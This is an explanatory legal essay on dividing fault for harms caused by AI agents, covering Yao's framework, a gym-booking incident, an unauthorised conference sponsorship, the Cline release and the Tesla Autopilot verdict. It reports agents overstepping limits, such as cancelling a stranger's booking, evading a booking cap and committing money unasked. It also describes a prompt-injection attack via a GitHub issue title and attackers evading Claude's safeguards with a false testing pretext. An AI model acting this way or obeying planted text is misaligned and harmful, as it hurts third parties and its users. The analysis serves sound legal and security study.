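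Before dividing the fault, a court would have to decide whether Heyneman owed the money. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, a program can form a contract with a person on its user's behalf. Swiss law might apply instead. If the deal bound Heyneman, he would bear the loss and seek compensation from Shortwave; otherwise, the loss would fall on whoever had relied on the promised money.

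### Yao's three kinds of interaction

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) offers a method for cases like these. Yao, a researcher at Stanford, starts from the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of acting together, in which two people must both intend the joint activity, fit their plans together, respond to each other and keep going, and all this must be common knowledge between them. Yao does not think AI agents meet these conditions, but they behave as if they do, so users trust them as they would a colleague and check their work less. Yao therefore uses the conditions to find where the cooperation failed, and takes the legal rules from older cases about people working together.

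| Kind of interaction | Who decides what | Older doctrine | Who mainly answers for the harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure tool use | The user controls every step | Defective products and failure to warn | The maker, if the tool was defective |
| Joint planning in which the agent acts | The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | The control test for independent contractors | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or knowingly approved the means |
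| Joint planning in which the agent advises | The agent recommends and a person carries it out | Professional malpractice and negligent misrepresentation | The professional, if the system disclosed its uncertainty; the developer, if it did not |
| Autonomous drift | The agent pursues an aim that the user never saw | An employee's departure from assigned work | The developer, under strict product liability |

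Under the control test, a person who directs how work is done is an employer and is generally liable for the worker's carelessness on the job. A person who only orders a result has hired an independent contractor and is generally not liable for the contractor's carelessness. Someone who tells an agent to arrange a speaking slot doesn't control whom it contacts or what it offers, so Yao compares the user to someone who hires a contractor.

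Yao's example of an advising agent is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Professionals have to question the advice they receive. Most of the blame would fall on the lawyers if the software had labelled the citations as unverified, but its developer might be liable for misrepresentation if the software had presented them as genuine search results.

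Yao applies a rule from employment to autonomous drift. An employer remains liable for an employee's small departure from the job (a detour), but not for a frolic, in which the employee abandons the job for private ends. The term comes from the English case *Joel v. Morison* (1834), in which the judge told the jury that a master was not liable for a servant "on a frolic of his own". Yao's example is a companion chatbot that moves towards encouraging self-harm although the user never asked for anything like it. Yao would end the user's responsibility there and hold the developer liable for selling a system that could drift without checking back. In California, AB 316 would stop the developer from arguing in its defence that the AI had acted autonomously.

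To sort a case, a court would examine the particular step that did the harm and ask four questions of the agent's log:

- Did a person set an overall goal?
- Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
- Was the step within the agent's stated abilities and permissions?
- Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that was irreversible or affected an outsider, without asking for confirmation?

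A harmful step is joint planning if a chain of smaller goals connects it to the user's goal, and drift if none does. It can be joint planning even if the user would have forbidden it. Whether the step was high-risk does not affect the category, but if it was, the agent should have asked before taking it.

The comparisons with older law are weaker than the table suggests. A person who hires a contractor can escape liability partly because the victim can sue the contractor, but nobody can sue an AI agent. Yao puts the developer or deployer in the contractor's place, which may be good policy but does not follow from the control test. The claimant would still have to prove that the developer or deployer was careless.

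The rule for drift has a larger gap, because American strict product liability generally does not cover purely financial loss. A displaced gym customer or an unpaid Davos sponsor would therefore recover nothing under it. *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (Herbosch, 2025) points out that even where strict liability applies, courts usually treat a harmful AI output as a design defect. The claimant then has to show that the developer could reasonably have made the product safer, which is close to proving negligence.

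### When the instruction is ambiguous

Yao treats the Davos sponsorship as joint planning, because paying for a sponsorship is a way of getting to speak. Yao thinks a general request for a slot or meetings should not authorise a five-figure payment. Shortwave could therefore be liable if it let the agent agree to payments without a spending cap or an approval step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly let the agent make any contract it chose.

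If Heyneman had written "arrange coffee with investors, and spend nothing", the agent would have broken an express limit, and his only lapse would be leaving it unsupervised. If he had written "get me on stage, whatever it costs", the sponsorship would be what he asked for. "Get me a speaking slot" falls between the two. Yao's method puts the coffee and speaking-slot instructions in the same category, although a jury would probably give Heyneman a larger share of the fault for the speaking-slot instruction because it is vaguer. The method therefore helps to identify who might be liable, but not how large each party's share should be.

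The gym request is harder to interpret. Andrew could have been asking whether the gym had a procedure for moving up, or telling the agent to get him there by any means. The security researcher Florian Roth argues that Andrew asked for something that no legitimate feature could provide. But a human assistant given the same request would probably have phoned the gym instead of crossing out a stranger's name.

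If the cancellation came after the request, it served Andrew's goal and counts as joint planning. If it came before, whether it counts depends on how broadly a court describes the goal. Removing a rival helps with "get me into this class" but not with "book me a class that has space". On the second, narrower description, the agent had drifted, and Andrew would owe nothing under Yao's rule.

The most useful part of Yao's answer to ambiguity is the duty to ask. A message such as "This would cancel another customer's place. Shall I go ahead?" would have taken almost no effort and cleared up the gym request. If an agent takes an irreversible step without asking, the vagueness of the instruction should do little to reduce the supplier's fault.

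### What makes a user more or less at fault

Juries already divide fault between users of automated systems and the companies that make them, as one did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. Several facts about the two cases here would probably influence a jury.

| Factor | Andrew | Heyneman |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissions | Let the agent act on his gym account without approving each step | Let the agent message strangers and negotiate overnight |
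| Warnings | The agent had apparently told him that it had got around the gym's booking limit | No warning before the deal is known |
| Expertise | Runs an AI company | Runs a technology start-up |
| Chance to check | Could have asked how the agent would move him up | Could have required approval before any message went out |
| Conduct afterwards | Tried to undo the cancellation and reported the flaw | Told the organisers that he could not pay |

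The warning seems to be the strongest point against Andrew. According to SigmaLive, he already knew that the agent had broken one of the gym's rules when he asked it for another favour. A careful person would have told it to stay within the rules. If the cancellation came before that request, this argument mostly fails, because the request could not have caused it.

General warnings count for less than specific ones. ASD (2026), a notice from the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, advises individuals to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review their actions, especially where these could affect other people. It appeared four months after the incident, so nobody could fault Andrew for not following it, though someone who does the same thing today has less of an excuse.

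Many agents have a setting that lets them act without approval. Yao would count a user's informed and specific choice of this setting against them. But permission to send replies automatically would not cover inventing damaging claims about someone, and permission to manage gym bookings would presumably not cover cancelling other people's.

Expertise should raise a user's share of the fault because experts can see the risk more easily. Herbosch proposes that users' responsibility should grow with their ability to make an informed choice. On that view, Andrew should bear more responsibility than a retired teacher who typed the same words into an app with its default settings.

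### Sparing ordinary users, or keeping them careful

Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* asks what Andrew could have done differently. Booking things is the standard example in advertisements for agents, and few people would think to add "without hacking anything". Users cannot inspect the model, and they may stop reading approval requests after the first fifty. Developers can fix a fault for all users at once and spread the cost among them through the price. Developers also write the contracts, and *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that consumers and others with little bargaining power may end up accepting most of the risk.

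On the other hand, only the user knows what the task is for, and some precautions take little effort. Graham Barlow of TechRadar now ends every prompt by telling the agent to use only options open to an ordinary user and to ask before doing anything irreversible. Such a line is unreliable, since Anthropic found that a similar reminder lost much of its effect within a few turns, but it is easy to add. Herbosch adds that if developers had to pay for every reckless use, they might hold back tools that are imperfect but valuable.

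The disagreement is partly about whether an agent is more like an employee or a contractor. Kyle Wild, a software engineer who lets agents text his friends and pay his parking tickets, told the New York Times that human employees make mistakes too. But an employer pays for an employee's mistakes on the job, even if the employer was careful. By that comparison, Andrew would owe the stranger's whole loss, because the agent removed the stranger for Andrew's benefit. Under Yao's comparison to a contractor, Andrew usually wouldn't be liable.

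The employee comparison suits a business that runs agents all day, sets their permissions and profits from their work. The contractor comparison seems fairer to a consumer who uses a finished product as advertised. Andrew falls between the two because he combined an open-source scaffold with a model he chose, making him his own deployer. About 30% of the fault seems reasonable for him if he asked before the cancellation, and 10% or less if he did not.

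### Who bears the user's share in Australia

In Australia, assigning the user a larger share of the fault can leave the victim with less money. The states and territories passed proportionate liability statutes in the early 2000s, when insurance premiums were rising sharply and well-insured professional firms objected to paying for other people's wrongs. In Victoria, where Andrew lives, the statute is Part IVAA of the Wrongs Act 1958. It covers claims for economic loss or property damage that arise from a failure to take reasonable care, but not claims for personal injury.

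The statutes impose several liability, and the court sets each defendant's share at what it considers just, given that defendant's responsibility.

*Hunt & Hunt v. Mitchell Morgan* (2013) shows how harsh this can be. Two men used forged documents to obtain a loan of about A$1 million, and the lender's law firm drafted the mortgage so badly that it secured nothing. The High Court of Australia, applying the similar statute in New South Wales, held that the firm owed only 12.5% of the loss. Both men were bankrupt, so the lender had little prospect of collecting the rest.

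Dividing fault into shares can also favour ordinary users. In 2014, a guest at a Melbourne apartment tower left a cigarette burning on a balcony, and the fire climbed the building's combustible cladding. In 2019, a Victorian tribunal assigned 3% of the responsibility to the smoker and divided the other 97% among the fire engineer, the building surveyor and the architect. Andrew's case is similar in that one person's small act led to harm through a system that professionals had left unsafe.

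The gym customer lost only a chance of a place. If a similar class elsewhere cost A$40 and the first person on the waitlist usually had a 75% chance of getting in, the loss was A$30. Nobody would sue over that, but the same arithmetic applies to larger losses. Suppose also that the gym spent A$20,000 on checking its bookings and compensating customers. In an invented example of how a court might divide the fault, the booking-software company bears 45%, Andrew 30%, Anthropic 10%, OpenClaw's makers 5%, and the gym 10% for its choice of software.

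| If Andrew cannot pay and everyone else can | Displaced customer (A$30 loss) | Gym (A$20,000 loss) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Victoria, with Andrew in the lawsuit | A$21 | A$12,000 |
| Victoria, with Andrew left out | A$30 | about A$17,100 |
| New South Wales, with Andrew left out but his fault counted | A$21 | A$12,000 |
| Joint and several liability, as in California | A$30 | A$18,000 |

The difference between the two states comes from how they treat the fault of people who are not parties to the lawsuit. A Victorian court cannot consider a nonparty's responsibility unless that person has died or is a company that has been wound up, so the gym would prefer to leave Andrew out and the software company would try to bring him in. A court in New South Wales can consider his responsibility whether or not he is a party.

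Both claimants would first have to establish a duty of care for purely financial loss. Australian courts are somewhat more open to such claims than American ones. In *Perre v. Apand* (1999), the High Court let potato growers recover for lost exports after a company supplied diseased seed to a neighbouring farm. The company knew that nearby growers were at risk, and the growers could not protect themselves. A gym customer could not protect a booking either, but it would be harder to show that Anthropic or OpenClaw's makers knew of a risk to that gym.

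The limits on liability have exceptions. Victoria makes a fraudulent defendant liable for the whole loss, and New South Wales does the same to a defendant who intended the loss. Queensland exempts claims by consumers, so a displaced customer there could seek the full A$30 from any liable company. The statutes also generally don't cover a claim that a supplier broke a firm contractual promise, if the claim doesn't allege carelessness.

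### When the log is missing or scattered

For Yao, the main evidence is the interaction log, a timestamped record of the user's instructions, the agent's messages and intermediate reasoning, its tool calls and any approvals. A log could settle the biggest factual dispute in the gym case, which is whether the cancellation came before or after Andrew asked to move up. The booking company's server should have recorded when the cancellation arrived, and WhatsApp recorded when Andrew made his request.

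In the Davos case, the log would show what Heyneman had written about money and whether Tasklet had offered him an approval step. If Tasklet had offered one and he had switched it off, he would bear more of the fault.

The company that faces liability often controls the log. Yao proposes that courts treat a missing or selective log as evidence of a defective design, and be allowed to presume that the missing records would have hurt the party responsible for keeping them. This goes further than current law. Under the American federal rules, a court can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if a party destroyed them intending to keep them from the other side, so the presumption does not apply to a company that never recorded the agent's steps. In Australia, *Jones v. Dunkel* (1959) allows a court to infer that evidence a party failed to produce would not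 have helped it, but the inference cannot supply evidence missing from the claimant's case.

Yao's presumption could also work against users. People normally run OpenClaw on their own machines, so the most complete log may be Andrew's. If he had deleted it, a court applying Yao's rule could presume that he had asked before the cancellation.

Claimants do not always need a log to show that somebody was careless. The law professor Anat Lior, quoted in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, gives the example of a self-driving car that runs a red light, where a court may infer fault from the event alone. A booking system should not let one customer's software cancel another customer's place, so a court might infer fault there too. But that would mainly be evidence against the booking company, and would show little about whether Anthropic trained the model carelessly.

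The problem grows with the number of suppliers, because each has its own records and trade secrets. IMDA's working group thought that finding all the facts would often cost too much or take too long, and that even then it might be unclear how to divide the blame. The group noted that strict liability would spare victims that dispute, but could leave suppliers with open-ended liability and give others less reason to be careful.

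American courts have occasionally shifted the burden of proof instead. In *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), a patient woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know which of the doctors and nurses had caused it. The California Supreme Court required all of them to explain what they had done. A customer whose booking vanished is in a similar position. But unlike the hospital staff, who had worked together, the suppliers of an agent may never have dealt with one another.

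The missing evidence hurts the gym more under proportionate liability. With joint and several liability, the gym could collect its A$18,000 by proving its case against the software company alone. In Victoria, if Andrew was in the lawsuit but could not pay, the gym would collect only A$9,000 with the same proof. To collect A$12,000, it would also have to prove that Anthropic and OpenClaw's makers were careless, using records it does not hold.

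## Planted instructions: the attacker as a further party

Nobody in the cases so far is known to have wanted the harm, but an outsider can also steer an agent into causing it. In prompt injection, someone places text where an agent will read it, such as an email, a web page or a bug report, and the agent treats it as an instruction. This works because the scaffold sends the model the user's request and the material to be read as one run of text, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart.

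Prompt injection adds an intentional wrongdoer, the attacker, to the careless parties. A jury will usually want to assign most of the fault to the attacker, who is also the party least likely to pay.

### The unauthorised Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding tool with millions of users. On December 21, 2025, its staff set up an agent to handle issues on GitHub, the site where Cline keeps its code. Issues are bug reports and requests that anyone with a GitHub account can post. The agent used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and could run commands. Its instructions included the title of each issue.

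The security researcher adnanthekhan (2026) explained in *Clinejection* that a stranger could therefore write a title that made the agent run the stranger's code, and could then steal the credentials Cline used to publish its software. In a copy of Cline's repository, Claude obeyed the planted instruction in every attempt.

The researcher reported the flaw to Cline on January 1, 2026, and tried three more times to reach the company, but received only a ticket number. On February 9, the researcher published the findings. Cline removed the agent the same day and began replacing its credentials, but it deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one working. The next day, an anonymous emailer told the researcher that stolen Cline credentials were still valid. The researcher told Cline, which replied that it had revoked them all.

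On February 17, someone used the surviving token to publish a version of Cline's command-line tool that also installed OpenClaw, the scaffold from the gym case. The release stayed up for about eight hours, according to Cline's notice in the GitHub Advisory Database, *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026). The notice rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and nothing else in the package had changed. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads during those eight hours.

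That last account treats the planted title as the established cause, which the evidence does not prove. In its notice, Cline blames a compromised token and does not mention the agent. adnanthekhan found signs of tampering in Cline's release system from January 31 to February 3 and calls the issue-handling agent the most obvious way in, but only presumes that the person behind the February release used it.

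This gap matters much more for a claim against Anthropic than for one against Cline. If the thief got the token some other way, Anthropic's model had nothing to do with the loss. Cline would still have left a stolen token active for eight days after trying to cancel it, despite a warning that the token still worked.

### Who might share the fault

Cline was both the deployer and the user of the issue-handling agent. It also configured the scaffold, which it built on a ready-made Anthropic component for GitHub. No court has divided the fault, so the shares below are illustrative, and they assume that the attacker used prompt injection.

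| Party | Illustrative share | Case against it | Best answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The attacker | 65% | Deliberately stole a token and published a false release | None |
| Cline | 30% | Let strangers' text reach an agent that could run commands; ignored warnings; cancelled the wrong token | It removed the agent on the day the flaw became public |
| Anthropic | 5% | Its model obeyed a stranger's text | Cline chose the settings that opened the agent to strangers |
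| People who installed the release | 0% | Installed an update without checking it | It came from Cline's official channel |

A user who had read the researcher's February 9 post might deserve a small share of the fault, because the post advised users to turn off automatic updates until Cline confirmed they were safe. But Cline wrote two days later that users did not need to take any action, so it could hardly blame them for leaving updates on.

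### How an absent criminal shrinks the victim's recovery

The real release did little damage. Suppose instead that it had carried malware and cost one firm $1,000,000, and that a jury assigned 70% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the tool maker and 10% to the firm, which had run the update on a machine full of live customer data. This example leaves out Anthropic to keep the sums simple, and assumes that neither the economic loss rule nor any disclaimer in the software's licence bars the claim.

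| Rule | The firm collects | The firm bears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several liability, with the attacker's fault counted | $200,000 | $800,000 |
| Several liability, with the attacker's fault left out | about $667,000 | about $333,000 |
| The tool maker must also answer for the attacker's share | $900,000 | $100,000 |

In the second row, the jury divides all the fault between the tool maker and the firm in the same two-to-one proportion. In the first row, a more wicked attacker gets a larger percentage of the fault, so the tool maker oddly pays less, even though its carelessness and the firm's loss are the same. California's AB 316 would not prevent a jury from assigning a share of fault to the attacker, who, unlike the agent, is a person.

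A jury put almost all the fault on the attacker after a murder at an Indianapolis motel. The owner had hired a maintenance man without checking his criminal record and given him a master keycard. The man walked off the job after two days, and the owner didn't take back the card or deactivate it. About a month after being hired, the man robbed and killed a guest, James Santelli. The jury set the damages at $2,070,000 and put 97% of the fault on the killer, 2% on the owner and 1% on Santelli, so the estate won $41,400.

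The trial judge found this split contrary to the weight of the evidence and ordered a new trial on the percentages. The Indiana Supreme Court upheld that order in *Santelli v. Rahmatullah* (2013). The keycard closely resembles Cline's token, and the evidence has a similar gap, since nobody proved that the killer had used the card to get into the room.

### Whether to compare carelessness with crime

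States disagree about whether a jury should compare one party's carelessness with another's intentional wrongdoing. Bublick (2003), in *The End Game of Tort Reform*, found that most courts that had faced the question refused to reduce a careless defendant's liability to account for an intentional wrongdoer's fault, though a growing minority allowed it.

Courts in the majority, such as those of Kansas and Tennessee, reason that a defendant should not escape liability by pointing to the crime it had a duty to prevent. Courts in the minority answer that a company guilty of a small lapse should not pay for what a murderer did, and that juries can weigh the difference. Some minority courts also have little choice, because their legislatures included intentional acts in the definition of fault. Indiana did so in 1995, and Alaska, Idaho and North Dakota have similar statutes. The Texas Legislature's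 *Civil Practice and Remedies Code* lets a defendant ask the court to designate even an unidentified criminal as a responsible third party, under the name "John Doe" or "Jane Doe".

When juries do compare fault, their percentages vary widely. An unidentified gunman shot James Carmichael in the parking lot of a CVS pharmacy in Atlanta. The jury put 95% of the fault on the store and 5% on Carmichael in a $45 million verdict, according to Law360's *How Ga. Hopes To Leash Injury Suits And Litigation Funders*. The Indiana jury put 2% on the motel owner, whose security was also poor.

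Georgia's legislature responded in 2025. In claims over poor security on a property, a judge must now set aside a verdict that does not assign the criminal a reasonable share of the fault, according to ATRA's *Comprehensive Tort Reform* (2025). Jones Day's *Georgia Enacts Major Tort Reform Legislation* (2025) adds that the act presumes that most of the fault belongs to the person who actually caused the injury. The act does not cover software, but a similar rule for injection would push most victims towards the $200,000 result.

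Leaving the criminal out is also risky for the victim in a state with a fault threshold. Bublick cites a Hawaii case in which a jury put 92% of the fault for a killing on the murderer, 5% on the victim and 3% on the apartment complex. The victim's side recovered nothing because the victim's share was larger than the complex's. If a jury assigns nearly all the fault to an attacker, a difference of one or two percentage points between the victim and the tool maker could likewise decide the whole claim.

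### Section 14 of the Restatement

The Restatement volume on apportionment lets juries compare intentional and negligent fault, but its section 14 protects many victims from recovering less as a result. The section applies to a defendant whose lapse was a failure to guard someone against "the specific risk of an intentional tort". Such a defendant must answer for the intentional wrongdoer's share as well as its own. In the example, the tool maker would owe $900,000 and could try to recover $700,000 from the attacker if the attacker were found.

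The word "specific" limits the rule. In an illustration from the Restatement, a driver deliberately rams another car, and the victim is seriously injured because a defective airbag fails to inflate. The airbag's maker owes only its own share, because airbags guard against crashes in general, not specifically against deliberate ramming. Bublick objects that the maker gets a windfall. If the same car had slid on ice into a tree, the maker would have owed the victim full damages for the same defect and injury.

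The Indiana court refused to adopt section 14 in *Santelli*. Indiana's statute had abolished joint and several liability in such cases and gave defendants no right of contribution, so section 14 would have made the motel owner pay the killer's share with no right to recover it from the killer. In California, a victim with a purely economic loss hardly needs section 14, since liability for economic damages is joint anyway. The European Union's new product liability rules also protect the victim, because a third party's act does not reduce what the maker of a defective product owes.

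Section 14 may also not cover many losses from injection. The Restatement leaves out many claims for purely financial loss, for which courts may want special rules. A 2002 uniform act has a similar rule, but only for personal injury and property damage. The firm might therefore have to argue, as PocketOS would, that erased data is damaged property. The 2002 rule also refers to a failure to restrain "another party", which could exclude an attacker whom nobody has identified or sued.

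### Whether injection is foreseeable enough

A tool maker that could not have foreseen an attack of this general kind was not negligent, so section 14 does not apply. But once a court finds that the tool maker should have guarded against injection, the section applies almost automatically, because injection is always deliberate. The tool maker's best argument against applying it is that its lapse was more like a defective airbag.

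That argument is sound for some lapses. The approval step missing in the venue's case would have stopped honest mistakes as well as attacks. Cline could similarly argue that limits on its agent's actions mainly guard against the model's own errors. It could not plausibly say this about the token, because the only reason to cancel a stolen credential is to stop a thief from using it.

The evidence that companies should expect injection is strong. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of software risks, has ranked it first among the risks of applications built on language models since 2023. adnanthekhan notes that the security company Aikido had publicly described the same misconfiguration that Cline used. From January 1, a detailed report about Cline's own agent was also available to the company, so a jury would hardly need to consider what companies in general could foresee.

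A better argument for defendants is that reasonable care may not stop every injection attack. Nobody has a complete defence, and the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that there may never be one. A company may not have been negligent if it isolated its agent from its credentials, monitored the agent and responded to warnings, but a new attack still succeeded. If it was not negligent, it would owe nothing under any of the rules above.

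Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* asks whether individuals and small businesses should bear the loss when an injection they could not have foreseen leads their agent to harm a third party. It favours contracts in which AI companies and their customers divide such risks and set terms for compensating outsiders. In return, the companies would be protected from tort claims. Outsiders, who never signed the contract, would then depend on how generous those terms were. Under existing negligence law, a user who asks an agent to summarise an email and knows nothing of injection probably bears little or no fault. It seems fair to expect much more of a company that invites the public to write to an agent holding its keys.

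### When the attacker is the user

The user is often a victim of an injection too, but in a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the users were the attackers. A group that Anthropic judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to try to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. The attackers told the model that it was doing defensive tests for a security company and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless.

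This merges the user's share of fault with the attacker's and leaves the victim with one fewer party that might pay. Suppose a victim lost $1,000,000 and a jury assigned 85% of the fault to the attackers, 5% to the developer and 10% to the victim for weak security. The victim would collect $50,000 from the developer under several liability, but $900,000 under section 14.

Judges who dislike that result are more likely to deny that the developer owed the victim any duty than to dispute the percentages of fault. American law does not generally require anyone to protect strangers from other people's crimes. Courts make exceptions where the defendant has a special relationship with the wrongdoer or with the victim, as a motel has with its guests. A court could reasonably find that Cline owed a duty to people who installed its software. The organisations targeted in the espionage campaign would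 instead have to rely on Anthropic's relationship with its customers, whose accounts it could monitor and close.

The attackers' lie about defensive testing reduces Anthropic's share of the fault only a little. It shows that they worked to get around the model's safeguards, but a developer should expect people who want help with a crime to lie about their purpose.

The attackers are intentional wrongdoers, so they could not expect to owe less because the victim's security was weak. California's highest court has also held that intentional wrongdoers cannot use Proposition 51 to reduce what they owe for non-economic damages, according to Gordon Rees Scully Mansukhani's *California Increases Potential Liability Exposure in Multi-Defendant Cases*. The attackers would owe the full $1,000,000, but a victim has little hope of collecting it from hackers who work for a foreign state.

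A claim against Anthropic would depend mostly on what it knew and when. Anthropic wrote that it detected the activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, and closed accounts as it identified them. If a break-in happened before the first alert, the victim would have to show that reasonable monitoring would have caught the group sooner. If the break-in came through an account that staff had already identified but left open, the claim would much more closely resemble the one over the motel keycard.

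## Benavides v. Tesla: a jury divides fault between maker and driver

In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 67% of the fault for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance software, on the driver and 33% on Tesla. This is the closest comparison for AI agents, since no jury is known to have divided the fault for an accident involving one. Autopilot is much simpler than an agent because it only steers and controls speed, but the driver had handed it part of a task and stopped checking its work.

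### The crash on Card Sound Road

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on a two-lane road in Key Largo, Florida, a few miles from home. Judge Beth Bloom of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida described what he and the car did in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). Autopilot was steering and holding the car to 45 miles an hour, the most it allowed on that kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62, and a dashboard message warned him that the cruise control would not brake.

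Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people standing beside it. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut off 1.65 seconds before the impact and gave only a visual alert.

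McGee admitted that he had not been looking. He testified that watching for stop signs was his job, not the car's, but that he had thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle.

Autopilot locks out a driver who keeps ignoring its reminders to hold the wheel, a penalty known as a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and went on using Autopilot. On the day of the crash, he had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla recorded this misuse but did not significantly restrict his access.

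### The design and warning claims

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. Bloom let two strict-liability claims go to trial, one for defective design and one for failure to warn. In Florida, a design can be defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the maker did not use a reasonable alternative design and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The jury must consider the state of the art at the time of manufacture.

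The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three features. Tesla (2025) answered each argument when it asked Bloom to overturn the verdict.

| Missing feature | The plaintiffs' argument | Tesla's answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Geofencing, which blocks Autopilot on unsuitable roads | The manual limited automatic steering to highways and limited-access roads, but the car allowed it on this one | Only one other 2019 car had geofencing, and that car offered hands-free driving |
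| A camera that watches the driver | Hands on the wheel do not prove that the driver is looking at the road | Only four cars had one, and checking for hands was normal practice |
| Warnings and braking for hazards outside the lane | The car had detected the Tahoe | No 2019 car could have stopped, and false alarms can cause crashes |

Geofencing seems to be the plaintiffs' best argument, because Tesla had written limits on where drivers should use Autopilot into its own manual and then built software that let drivers ignore them. The braking argument is weaker because McGee was pressing the accelerator, and Tesla says the plaintiffs never identified a car that would have stopped.

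Causation was hard to prove for all three. The plaintiffs' experts conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone in any car, and drivers without Autopilot have also run that stop sign. The plaintiffs had to persuade the jury that he took his eyes off the road partly because he trusted the software. Bloom wrote that McGee's careless driving did not automatically make him solely responsible, particularly since he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision (Stempel, 2025, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*). She let the warning claim proceed partly because drivers might struggle to find information about Autopilot's risks in a manual on the car's touchscreen.

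### Marketing that invites over-reliance

Tesla's marketing is one possible explanation for McGee's trust. Before he bought the car, a Tesla commercial said, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Tesla had staged parts of the commercial, and one car crashed during filming. In 2017, chief executive Elon Musk said that in about two years owners would be able to sleep while their cars drove them. Two days before McGee's crash, Musk predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

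The plaintiffs had no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard those statements, and he said that Musk had not influenced his purchase. But he had probably watched videos about the car's features, including one of people driving with their hands off the wheel. A survey that Tesla had commissioned in Germany also found that 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself.

Years after the crash, the American road-safety regulator concluded that the name "Autopilot" was misleading and that the software did too little to keep drivers attentive. Such a late finding is weak evidence of what Tesla knew in 2019. A warning that followed a fatal Tesla crash in 2016 is better evidence. Federal accident investigators recommended then that carmakers limit such systems to the conditions they had designed them for, and Tesla did not respond.

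Marketing of this kind can change both shares of fault, because it suggests that the maker should have expected drivers to trust the system too much and makes a driver's trust look more reasonable. But Bloom dismissed the victims' separate claim for negligent misrepresentation, because Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement and neither victim had. The same rule would defeat such a claim by the stranger on the gym waitlist, who had probably never seen an advertisement for the agent. PocketOS would have a stronger claim, because its founder says he relied on Cursor's advertised guardrails.

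### The missing crash data

The jury also heard evidence about how Tesla had handled the data from McGee's car. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla said it had failed to produce the evidence earlier by mistake. In its motion after the trial, Tesla argued that Bloom had already rejected an accusation of bad faith and should not have let the plaintiffs suggest a cover-up to the jury.

That complaint looks weaker now. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Bloom penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. An independent researcher had recovered crash data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

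### What Tesla owes for the victims' losses

The jury set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which $59 million was for Benavides Leon's parents, according to the law firm Hanson Bridgett, and $70 million for Angulo. Tesla's 33% share comes to about $42.6 million. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) lists it as $19.5 million for the estate and $23.1 million for Angulo.

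Tesla owes only this part because Florida applies several liability. The jury could count McGee's fault even though he was not a defendant. The Florida Supreme Court had allowed this in *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), in which a passenger sued another motorist but not her husband, who was driving the car she was in.

Parameter reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. The amount does not appear to be public. Under several liability, his payment does not change what Tesla owes, because it covers only his share. His 67% share comes to about $86.4 million, which few drivers could pay.

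The table shows what Tesla would owe in compensatory damages under other rules. The $1 million settlement is an invented figure.

| Rule | McGee settled for $1 million | McGee never settled and cannot pay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Several liability, as in Florida | $42.6 million | $42.6 million |
| California's rule | $42.6 million | $42.6 million |
| Uniform Comparative Fault Act | $42.6 million | $129 million |
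| Full joint and several liability, less any settlement money | $128 million | $129 million |

California's rule gives the same result as Florida's because the whole award was for non-economic harm. The results would differ for the losses that agents cause, which are mostly economic. Under the Uniform Act, the settlement removes McGee's full 67% from the claim.

### Why the punitive damages were not divided

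The jury also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages. These punish a defendant and discourage similar conduct rather than compensate the victim, so there is no shared loss to divide. The jury set the sum for Tesla's conduct alone, and McGee's 67% share of the fault did not reduce it. If McGee had been a defendant, the jury would have had to decide separately whether he deserved punishment.

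The plaintiffs could win on design and warnings without proving that Tesla was careless, but for punitive damages they also had to meet a higher standard of proof, with clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence. In car-defect cases, Florida courts require a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because accident investigators had warned Tesla and the company could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads.

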